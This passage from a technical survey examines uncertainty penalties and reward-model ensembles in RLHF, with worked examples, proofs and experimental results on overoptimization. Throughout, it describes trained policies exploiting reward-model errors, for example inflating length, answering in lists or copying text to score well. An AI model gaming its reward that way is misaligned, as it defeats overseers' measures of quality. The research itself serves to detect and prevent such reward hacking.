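- Uncertainty-weighted: r̄ − λ · (variance across the models)

Suppose five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give a rival response 1.5. Under the mean, the first response ranks higher, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. The rival ranks higher under the worst case, 1.5 to 1, and under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, 1.5 to 0. Taking the worst case prevents overrating as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. If all five models had given the first response a 6, its score would be 6 under every rule.

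In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution P, such as the spread of an ensemble's scores. An imaginary adversary may replace P with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence. The penalized reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

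minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ P)

Let Q* be P with each reward's probability multiplied by exp(−r/β) and then rescaled. The expression above equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_P[exp(−r/β)]. The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

−β log E_P[exp(−r/β)]

The argument is the same as the one that gave the optimal policy π₁, with the sign of the reward reversed. As β grows, the adversary is penalized more for changing P, so the formula approaches the mean. It approaches the worst case as β goes to zero. If P is Gaussian, the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β) exactly, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

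The Gaussian version can be far too harsh when P has another shape. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the results are:

| β | Exact formula | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −18 |

No model in the ensemble scored the response below 1, so none of the scores supports a reward of 0 or −18. One surprisingly high score raises the variance as much as one surprisingly low score.

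Hahami and colleagues also use the KL coefficient β for the adversary's penalty, but only for simplicity, and they say that the two could differ. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, this choice would subtract 5 points from a response whose reward has a standard deviation of just 0.1 points. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning λ freely partly compensates for inaccurate variance estimates.

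The case for penalizing uncertainty is that P may be wrong, or that bad outcomes matter more than good ones. A developer who fully trusted P and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign, β log E_P[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. But the size of the penalty also depends on P. If the estimated σ is half of what it should be, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Small ensembles add to the error. For Gaussian scores, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five models and 32% with twenty. Hahami and colleagues therefore call calibration a prerequisite for using their formula.

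### Tests on fixed benchmarks

*RewardUQ* (February 2026), the broadest comparison of these methods, covers head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and two other collections with 77,000 and 273,000. The test was RewardBench, a fixed set of response pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

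The expected calibration error was generally below 0.1 for all methods. But it measures the calibration of the preference probabilities, which are computed from the average scores without the uncertainty estimate u. A single reward model with no such estimate could do equally well.

*RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates by building an interval around each score, for example two standard deviations either way for the head ensemble. The intervals for two responses give an upper and a lower bound on the probability that one is preferred to the other. The bound calibration error measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside these bounds. It was below 0.01 for the two models examined most closely and usually below 0.04 elsewhere, though it rose sharply for a head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model. Very wide intervals would bring this error to zero, so a low error does not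 mean the intervals are informative.

A ranking score makes up for this weakness. It treats a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. If W is the share of correct predictions, C the share that are confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong, then

ranking score = C/(W + 0.2 · (1 − W)) − F/((1 − W) + 0.2 · W)

If 80% of predictions are correct, 50% are confident and correct, and 5% are confident and wrong, the score is about 0.46. Very wide intervals would give a score of zero, because no prediction would be confident.

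The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when the training data were UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed improved a great deal when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Their uncertainty estimates cover only the new head and leave out any uncertainty about what the starting model learned from those pairs.

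*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates apart from the complications of policy training. Its RewardBench results compare the methods cleanly, but do not show which one to trust after the policy has changed.

Other checks also use fixed data. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, reports a calibration error of only 2.76% on the benchmark RM-Bench. It converts score differences into probabilities with a two-parameter formula, fitted on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half. The result shows that the scores can be calibrated when labels from the test distribution are available. Calibrating this way during RLHF would require new labels each time the policy changed.

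Sun and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimate on ordinary chat and on unfamiliar data, which included two mathematics datasets, a legal one, and one each in Chinese and Japanese. Their estimate was higher on the unfamiliar data, while the spread of a five-model ensemble's scores was about the same on every dataset. If the ensemble's models had different zero points, that could explain part of this similarity, because it would add the same spread to every dataset. The overlap measure is also ambiguous, because it also rises when a model gives all the responses in a dataset similar scores.

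This test also did not measure whether the reward model was wrong more often on the unfamiliar data. Subject matter can be a poor predictor of how often a reward model is wrong. On RewardBench, the same reward model picked the better response in 96% of chat pairs and 96% of reasoning pairs, but in only 50% of difficult chat pairs.

### Calibrated predictions with weak uncertainty estimates

Gleave and Irving tested directly whether uncertainty is higher where the error is larger. Their 2022 experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and reward models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. They began with active learning, using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next. The reward model was no more accurate with 4,096 labels chosen this way than with 4,096 chosen at random.

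Either poor uncertainty estimates or a poor rule for choosing comparisons might have caused this failure. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle. They drew new labels from its predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on some of them. Because they knew the oracle's probabilities, they could calculate each ensemble's error on every pair and compare it with the variance across the ensemble's members.

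The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. The larger figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on a different random half of the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated against human labels, so a calibration plot alone would have given no reason to doubt the uncertainty estimates.

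Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. They suggested pretraining several models separately, or finding methods that need less variety. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by building an ensemble of separately pretrained models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* repeated the explanation in August 2026.

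### Artificial shifts

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) deliberately changes the test data for an open reward model trained on English text. It starts with a set of English summaries with human preferences and translates the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table shows averages over the three languages.

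| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Shifted responses did much more harm than shifted prompts. This is a problem for RLHF, where the responses can change even when the prompts stay the same.

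In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. With a moderate number of changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This didn't make the predictions useful, since a model that is right half the time with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence was the greater problem close to the training data, where responses still looked normal enough for the model to be confident.

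An optimized policy may well produce responses of that kind, fluent and familiar in most respects, but this is an analogy. LeVine and colleagues say that their word changes do not represent any real-world shift, and that it is unclear whether the original preference still holds for heavily scrambled text. They measured the confidence of a single reward model, not any of the estimators above.

One proposed method detects unfamiliar pairs of responses from their two reward scores, r₁ and r₂, alone. It computes −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), and a higher value is supposed to mean less familiar text. Given one pair of translated summaries and one pair in English, the method ranked the translated pair as less familiar about 73% of the time. But the value falls whenever either score rises, so a policy trained to get high scores would make its responses look more familiar even if they were becoming less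 so.

### The missing test data

None of these benchmark and artificial-shift tests uses responses from a policy trained against the reward model under examination. RewardBench uses fixed pairs of responses, Gleave and Irving used existing summaries, and LeVine and colleagues altered text without regard to its score. Zhang and colleagues are a partial exception because they compared uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold reward on responses logged during PPO.

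Even on responses from the trained policy, the usual measures would miss some failures. Gleave and Irving report how uncertainty correlates with the size of the error, regardless of its direction, but a policy gains only from responses that the reward model overrates. An estimate could be high for every underrated response and low for every overrated one, and still correlate with error. Calibration within pairs can also miss an error common to both responses. A more relevant test would have people compare responses from the trained policy with responses from the reference policy, then check whether the uncertainty was high where the reward model had overrated the trained policy's response. It would need to cover several KL divergences, since an estimate that works at 5 nats may fail at 50.

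Reward models for partial solutions have a further source of error. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that score an unfinished chain of reasoning by the probability that continuing it leads to a correct answer. This probability depends on which policy does the continuing. If q₁ is the success rate of the policy that produced the training data and q₂ that of the policy now in use, then

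predicted score − q₂ = (predicted score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

More data from the old policy can reduce the first term but not the second. When a weak policy wrote the continuations, the predictions were too high on average for both familiar and unfamiliar problems. In standard RLHF, people judge complete responses, so the second term disappears.

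## Why does optimization find the errors that an uncertainty estimate misses?

An uncertainty penalty provably works if the uncertainty estimate is never smaller than the reward model's error. The four-line proof also shows which responses the estimate has to be right on, and developers don't test it on most of these.

### When a penalty is guaranteed to work

The theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a policy that picks the action with the highest average reward in past data. Suppose 100 actions all have a true reward of 0, and each rating has a standard deviation of 1. Ninety-nine of the actions have 100 ratings each, and the last has one. The highest of the 99 averages is typically about 0.25, and the single rating exceeds this about 40% of the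 time. When it does, it overstates the reward by almost 1 point on average.

The overstatement arises even though none of the averages is biased, because the policy selects on the same noise that causes the error. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The overstatement also occurs when all candidates have equally noisy scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. If noise makes up half the variance of the measured values, the highest score among 100 candidates overstates that candidate's true value by about 1.25 standard deviations.

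A penalty solves the problem in the first example. Subtracting three standard errors takes 3 points from the action with one rating and 0.3 points from each of the others. The action with one rating then has the highest score only about one time in 600.

For the general result, let r(y) be the predicted reward of a response, r\*(y) its true reward and u(y) the uncertainty estimate. Assume that r and r\* differ by at most u for every response. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r − u, and π_c any policy we want to compare it with, such as the best possible one. Writing Ê and E_c for averages over their responses,

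E_c[r\*] ≤ E_c[r + u]

= E_c[r − u] + 2E_c[u]

≤ Ê[r − u] + 2E_c[u]

≤ Ê[r\*] + 2E_c[u]

The first and last lines use the bound on the error, and the third holds because π̂ maximizes r − u. The optimized policy is therefore worse than the comparison policy by at most 2E_c[u]. The argument also works with a KL penalty if we subtract each policy's β · KL from its reward. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) gives an equivalent proof, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the result from average reward to measures of risk.

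The first line requires that the reward model not underrate the comparison policy's responses by more than u, and the last line requires that it not overrate the optimized policy's responses by more than u. A validation set usually contains responses from the reference policy, which neither line uses unless that policy is chosen for comparison. A bound that held on average over the relevant responses would be enough. But because π̂ depends on r and u, its responses aren't known in advance, so Jin and colleagues require the bound to hold for every case at once.

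Such a bound has to be wide. Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features. If the ratings have unit variance, one of their penalties amounts to √(2d · log(d/0.05)) standard errors at 95% confidence, or about 97 standard errors for a linear head with 512 features. A sharper calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 24, still far more than the two in a usual interval for one response.

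Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a version for human comparisons that needs no separate estimate u. They train the policy against an adversarial reward model, chosen to minimize the policy's advantage over a baseline policy while still fitting the comparisons well. The data must cover the comparison policy's responses but need not cover the bad responses that the trained policy might exploit.

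The bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 3 and the most favorable values for everything else, the bound falls below one point only after about 220,000 comparisons, more than three times as many as UltraFeedback contains.

The proof also assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, but no setting does so in the earlier example about response length. Every slope that fits the comparisons gives the highest score to the 400-word response, so an adversary that must choose among these reward models cannot correct the error.

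### Assuming that uncertainty bounds error

Some methods simply assume that uncertainty bounds the reward error. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, April 2026) assumes that the expected size of the error is at most f(σₘ, σₕ), where σₘ is the disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates, σₕ is the disagreement among raters, and f increases with both.

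The assumption helps only if f is small when both uncertainties are small, which amounts to assuming that there are no large errors where the ensemble and the raters agree. An increasing f doesn't guarantee this. If f were 10 when both uncertainties are zero, the reward could be wrong by 10 points even where agreement is perfect. Singha's proof that the learning rule converges to a unique solution doesn't use the assumption, and it would hold even if the uncertainties were arbitrary fixed numbers.

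The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 + λU, where U is a weighted sum of the two uncertainties. This penalizes uncertainty only if the value is positive. An action with a value of −2 and λU = 3 scores −0.5, so it ranks above an action with a value of −1 and no uncertainty. In RLHF the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, so a developer would have to choose it before using this formula.

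Singha tested the method on small grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated raters. On a 10 × 10 grid, visits to trap squares with a misleading reward fell from about 4,290 to 274. This shows that the discount can work when uncertainty is high around the traps, but not that the assumption holds for a reward model trained on text. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* acknowledges that severe shift during policy optimization may make its intervals less reliable, because the held-out data used to compute them come from the training distribution.

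### One response in a thousand

In an invented example where the bound fails on a rare response, a prompt has three possible responses and the KL coefficient β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −2 | 4 |

The reward model scores A and B correctly but scores C 6 points too high. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.10. Training multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁸, or about 2,981. C's share rises from 0.1% to about 65%, and the average true reward falls to −1.13.

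Now suppose the developer subtracts the Gaussian penalty σ²/(2β). With β at 0.5, this is simply σ². If the estimate is zero for A and B, the result depends on σ for C:

| σ for C | Penalty | Share of C after training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65% | −1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 63% | −1.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | −0.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.06% | 0.45 |

With σ = 2, the policy is almost as good as one trained on the true rewards. The guarantee would require a penalty of 6, the full size of the error, but a smaller one is enough here because C starts out so rare. With σ = 0.2, the penalty has almost no effect. σ would have to be about 1.1 just to keep training from making the policy worse than the reference.

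The choice between σ = 0.2 and σ = 2 is hard to check on the reference policy's responses, because only 0.2% of pairs from that policy contain C. A validation set of 1,000 pairs would have about two. The expected calibration error is tiny, about 0.002, as with the flattering responses in the earlier example. With σ = 0.2, intervals of two standard deviations contain the true reward for 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, but only 37% of the trained policy's.

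The earlier formula for the trained policy shows why training finds this error. With e(y) again the reward model's error and p(y) the penalty, it becomes

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r\*(y)/β) · exp((e(y) − p(y))/β)

Among responses of equal quality, maximizing the penalized reward favors those whose reward is overestimated by the most after subtracting the uncertainty penalty. A large penalty cancels a large overestimate, so the policy gains most from large overestimates that receive a small penalty. Optimization therefore selects for flaws in the uncertainty estimate even without a deliberate search for them.

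Raising β weakens this selection. Without an uncertainty penalty, the average true reward in the example peaks at about 0.15 when β is about 1.3, but finding that β requires knowing the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty may also fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a worthless response has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and a predicted reward of 10,000. Raising its probability to 0.1% adds only about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 10 points to the average predicted reward. Bounded or light-tailed rewards rule out this failure, although C's error in the example is bounded and still does a lot of harm.

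*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) instead uses the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL does. In the three-response example, replacing 0.5 · KL with 0.25 · χ² leaves C at 0.9% and gives an average true reward of 0.26 without an uncertainty estimate. But the penalty depends only on how much more likely a response becomes, so it also limits B, which ends at 28% rather than 45%.

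### Stable predictions and fresh data

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that refitting the reward model or checking the policy with a second reward model is not sufficient to find such errors. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, then suddenly drops to zero near the maximum dose. Suppose the outcome is 1 at the best dose, 0.99, and 0 at a dose of 1.

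A straight line through the origin fits almost all of this curve, with a mean squared error of 0.003. But optimization would choose a dose of 1, where the line's prediction is highest, at 0.995, and the true value is 0. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so every large random subset gives the same line, and an ensemble of models fitted to such subsets would show no disagreement at the chosen dose. A second model fitted to fresh data would also predict 0.995, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

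The error here occurs because the model is too simple to fit the curve, but a more flexible model may not fix it. Developers usually regularize flexible models, which pulls their predictions toward zero where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the model family can represent the true function, yet regularization alone causes a large error at the chosen decision. A reward model could similarly score a rare kind of bad response too close to average. Every member of an ensemble with the same regularization would tend to make this mistake.

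They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could produce higher employment than random assignment. A standard evaluation based on a fitted model still reported gains of about 60%, and these gains were stable across resampled data.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

In August 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separated the errors that an ensemble can detect from those it cannot. Suppose the error of each of J reward models is c + dⱼ, where c is common to all of them and dⱼ is specific to model j. If these parts are independent and average zero, then

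variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(d)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(d)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so the shared error c cancels out. But the policy trains on the mean score, which contains all of c.

Disagreement can therefore rank ensembles in the wrong order. Four reward models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(d) = 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.075, and the error variance of their average is about 1.03. Another four with Var(c) = 0 and Var(d) = 1 have ten times the disagreement, 0.75, but the error variance of their average is only 0.25.

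Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the error that the models do not share. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J models are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In a test with four open reward models from three model families, this number was about 1.5. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the test used another reward model's scores in place of the true quality, and any independent noise in those scores looks like an error common to all four models.

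No analysis of the scores alone can recover c. Suppose every reward model gives C a score close to 4. The true reward may be 4 with no shared error, or −2 with a shared error of 6, and the scores would be the same in both cases. In general, one can add any function to the true reward and subtract it from every model's error without changing the scores. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels for these responses or a program that checks the answers, or else an assumption about how the errors behave.

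### What the search guarantees need

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also bounds the damage from sampling K responses and keeping the one with the highest average score. Apart from any offset that applies to the whole prompt, that score overstates the response's quality by at most √(2v · log K) in expectation. On average, the selected response is worse than the best of the K by at most twice that amount.

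The number v must limit the tails of the error distribution, which roughly means that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The ordinary variance can be much too small for this. In the three-response example, the error is 6 with probability 0.001 and otherwise zero, so its variance is about 0.036. With v = 0.036, the formula would limit the overstatement to about 0.7 points for K = 1,000. But 1,000 samples include C about 63% of the time, and C is always selected when it appears, so the actual overstatement averages about 3.8 points. The smallest valid v is about 2.6, or 72 times the variance.

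Instead of choosing v, one can use bounded scores and estimate the variance against two outside measures of quality whose errors are uncorrelated. The resulting bound includes a margin for the limited sample. On grade-school math problems, where a program could check the answers, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the margin for a sample of 80 pairs was about 0.61. This made the bound too wide to be informative in any of the 855 settings, and a useful bound would have required about 100,000 pairs. Dropping the margin would be unsafe. In the three-response example, a sample of 80 pairs would contain no C about 85% of the time, which would make the estimated variance zero.

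Ensembles still helped in that test. When choosing among 32 answers, an ensemble of five reward models picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, and its scores overstated quality less. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the ensemble's average score led to a correct choice 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the average alone, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so there was little room to improve.

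The search bounds also apply when each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, but only if the error still averages zero given everything seen so far and v still limits its tails. A policy trained on the scores moves toward responses with positive errors, so the error may no longer average zero. In the three-response example without a penalty, training raises the average error from 0.006 points to about 3.9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* therefore excludes policies that train alongside their evaluators when the zero-average condition fails.

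## Do uncertainty penalties hold up when a policy is trained against them?

A penalty is guaranteed to work only if the uncertainty estimate covers the reward model's error on responses that training has yet to produce. Nobody can check this in advance, so researchers have trained policies against uncertainty-aware rewards and looked at the results. Nearly all of them report whether the final policy is better, but few report whether the uncertainty was high on the responses that the reward model overrated. A better policy doesn't show that it was, because a penalty can also improve a policy just by limiting how much training changes it.

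### What ensembles gain

Coste and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on language models in 2023. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each of the five reward models had 44 million. For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Combining the five scores raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The gold reward never fell under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, and it fell under the plain mean only when labels were flipped.

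PPO was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times as large. Four reward models did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse. The advantage persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy.

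These reward models all started from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that this makes ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times for every task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

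The same reward models often disagreed once they had to choose among new responses. Two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also rated each other's choices higher than models from other runs did, apparently because they shared some errors.

Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries these ensembles chose beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. In RLHF, the judge's score often fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single models, and it happened with separately pretrained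 ensembles only when the members had 220 million parameters. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons, detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did, so a judge trained on the same data probably misses some of it.

The rule for combining the scores mattered little in these tests. Subtracting the standard deviation worked slightly better on summaries with the smaller reward models, but the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. So much of the gain must come from averaging, which cancels independent errors, rather than from penalizing disagreement. The penalty mattered more in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where flipped labels added a lot of independent noise.

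Sun and colleagues compared the same rules with their probabilistic reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using 8-billion-parameter reward models. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's responses against those of GPT-4o. The policy won 14.6% of these comparisons before training.

| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
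| Ensemble of five, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, uncertainty-weighted | 896 | 47.8% |
| Probabilistic model with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 256 steps but barely changed its height. The overlap penalty delayed the peak and raised it, but the win rate still declined afterwards. A developer without a trustworthy judge would not know to stop at step 960.

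### Exploits that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs of their trained policies and found five habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent, including answering in lists. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the raters had shown no overall preference for them. After RLHF against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists. The reward models must have learned to favor lists by generalizing from the data in a similar way.

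Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of the summaries. In this case the labels did contain a weak preference, since preferred summaries in the Reddit data were slightly longer than rejected ones. The reward models extended that preference to summaries far longer than any that raters had judged. The policies also copied about twice as much text from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

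The ensemble in this analysis averaged its members' scores, so the results don't directly show what a disagreement penalty would have done. A penalty might have helped a little with the lists, because only three of the five policies trained on one member each reached the 50% level. It would probably have done less about length, because summaries grew substantially under every member, and an error that all members share produces no disagreement.

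Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members differ mainly in how they score responses near the boundary between good and bad, and may extrapolate in the same direction far from the data. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness. They recommend an estimate that explicitly represents how far a response is from the training comparisons.

### Uncertainty and error during training

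The last-layer estimate of Zhang and colleagues is of this type because it grows as a response's embedding moves away from those in the training data. They also checked it on a policy's own outputs by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model of the same size, with β set to zero to cause severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps they recorded responses and compared the uncertainty with the gap between the proxy reward and the score of a 13-billion-parameter gold model.

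On both dialogues and Reddit summaries, the uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not track the gap on the summaries, and neither did that from an ensemble of five. For a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method applied to the same embeddings, uncertainty on the summaries rose too early, between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still roughly agreed.

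This is the most direct test among the penalty experiments, but it compares averages over the course of training. The policy's distance from the reference and the reward model's error both grow with time, so the KL divergence, and perhaps even the step number, would probably have tracked the gap too. A penalty on individual responses depends on the estimate picking out the overrated responses among those sampled at the same step, and the plots don't show whether it can.

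The policy in this test was also not rewarded for keeping the uncertainty low. When Zhang and colleagues included the uncertainty in the training objective, the uncertainty stayed stable. Coste and colleagues saw something similar in their ensembles. With flipped labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, and only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

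A policy penalized for uncertainty should produce responses with low estimated uncertainty, whether or not it also avoids reward model errors. Low estimated uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty worked. The gold reward is better evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, it stayed high under the uncertainty-aware objective but fell under ordinary PPO. A stricter test would compare reward model errors on responses from penalized and unpenalized policies at the same level of estimated uncertainty. If the errors were larger for the penalized policy, it would have learned to produce responses whose errors the uncertainty estimate misses.

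### Other explanations for the better policies

The objective of Zhang and colleagues, called AdvPO, does not penalize responses one by one. An imaginary adversary picks a single set of output weights for the reward model, within the range that the data leave open, to make the whole policy look as bad as possible. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset. The adversary can lower the policy's average lead over the reference responses by

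b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

M is the matrix built from the training embeddings, and b sets the size of the range. Because g is an average, deviations in opposite directions cancel. If half of the policy's responses differ from the reference by a vector v and the other half by −v, g is zero and nothing is deducted, whereas a penalty on each response would deduct b√(vᵀM⁻¹v) from each one.

The cancellation is right if the only errors are in the output weights, since a wrong weight that overrates one half underrates the other by the same amount. The cancellation is wrong if the reward model overrates both halves, for example because it scores both very formal and very casual answers too highly. No choice of linear weights on those embeddings would reveal that error.

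For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained on human preferences. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when the two results conflicted or GPT-4 rated the pair a tie. On 100 Reddit posts, AdvPO won 75 comparisons against PPO, lost 18 and tied 7. On 200 dialogues, it won 31% and lost 20%.

The reference responses may explain much of the result on summaries. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 wins against 39 losses, a difference that could be chance with only 100 posts. AdvPO without reference responses lost to the full version 74 to 17, about as badly as PPO did.

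The choice of checkpoint also favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest predicted reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they looked for a high predicted reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Overoptimization inflates the predicted reward, so the PPO rule tends to select a policy that is already overoptimized. Some of AdvPO's improvement may therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop. Using uncertainty only for that purpose would still be valuable, and it would be safer than a penalty because the policy would never train against the estimate.

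The overlap penalty of Sun and colleagues has an odd side effect. During training, they subtract 10 times a response's average overlap with up to a million recent responses from the policy itself. Suppose all the recent responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| New response | Overlap | Penalty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
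| Mean 4, standard deviation 3 | 0.52 | 5.2 | −1.2 |

Between the two high-scoring responses, the penalty favors the more certain one, as intended. But it also turns a 4-point lead over an ordinary response into one of almost 13 points. The method still worked better in Sun and colleagues' experiments than subtracting the standard deviation. The weight of 10 was important, because a weight of zero gave roughly the results of an ordinary reward model, and with a weight of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues checked the uncertainty only on fixed datasets, so nobody knows whether it was high on the responses that caused the later decline.

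A different approach leaves the reward unchanged and makes it more costly to depart from the reference policy where the reward is uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, weight the KL penalty by the variance σ² of the reward estimate:

(expected score) − β · (average of σ² · log(π/π₀))

Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives

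π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − ν)/(βσ²) − 1)

The constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one. A response becomes more likely only if its score exceeds ν by more than βσ². The paper's formula has r/(βσ²) in the exponent and omits ν. This formula cannot be right in general, because adding 10 points to every score would change the policy it gives but not the policy that maximizes the objective.

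Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the weighting and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. The average true reward was statistically the same with and without the weighting, but it varied less between the weighted policies. In one combination, the policy was GPT-2, the reward came from ten heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The weighting lowered the variance between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies worse than the reference from 29% to 5%.

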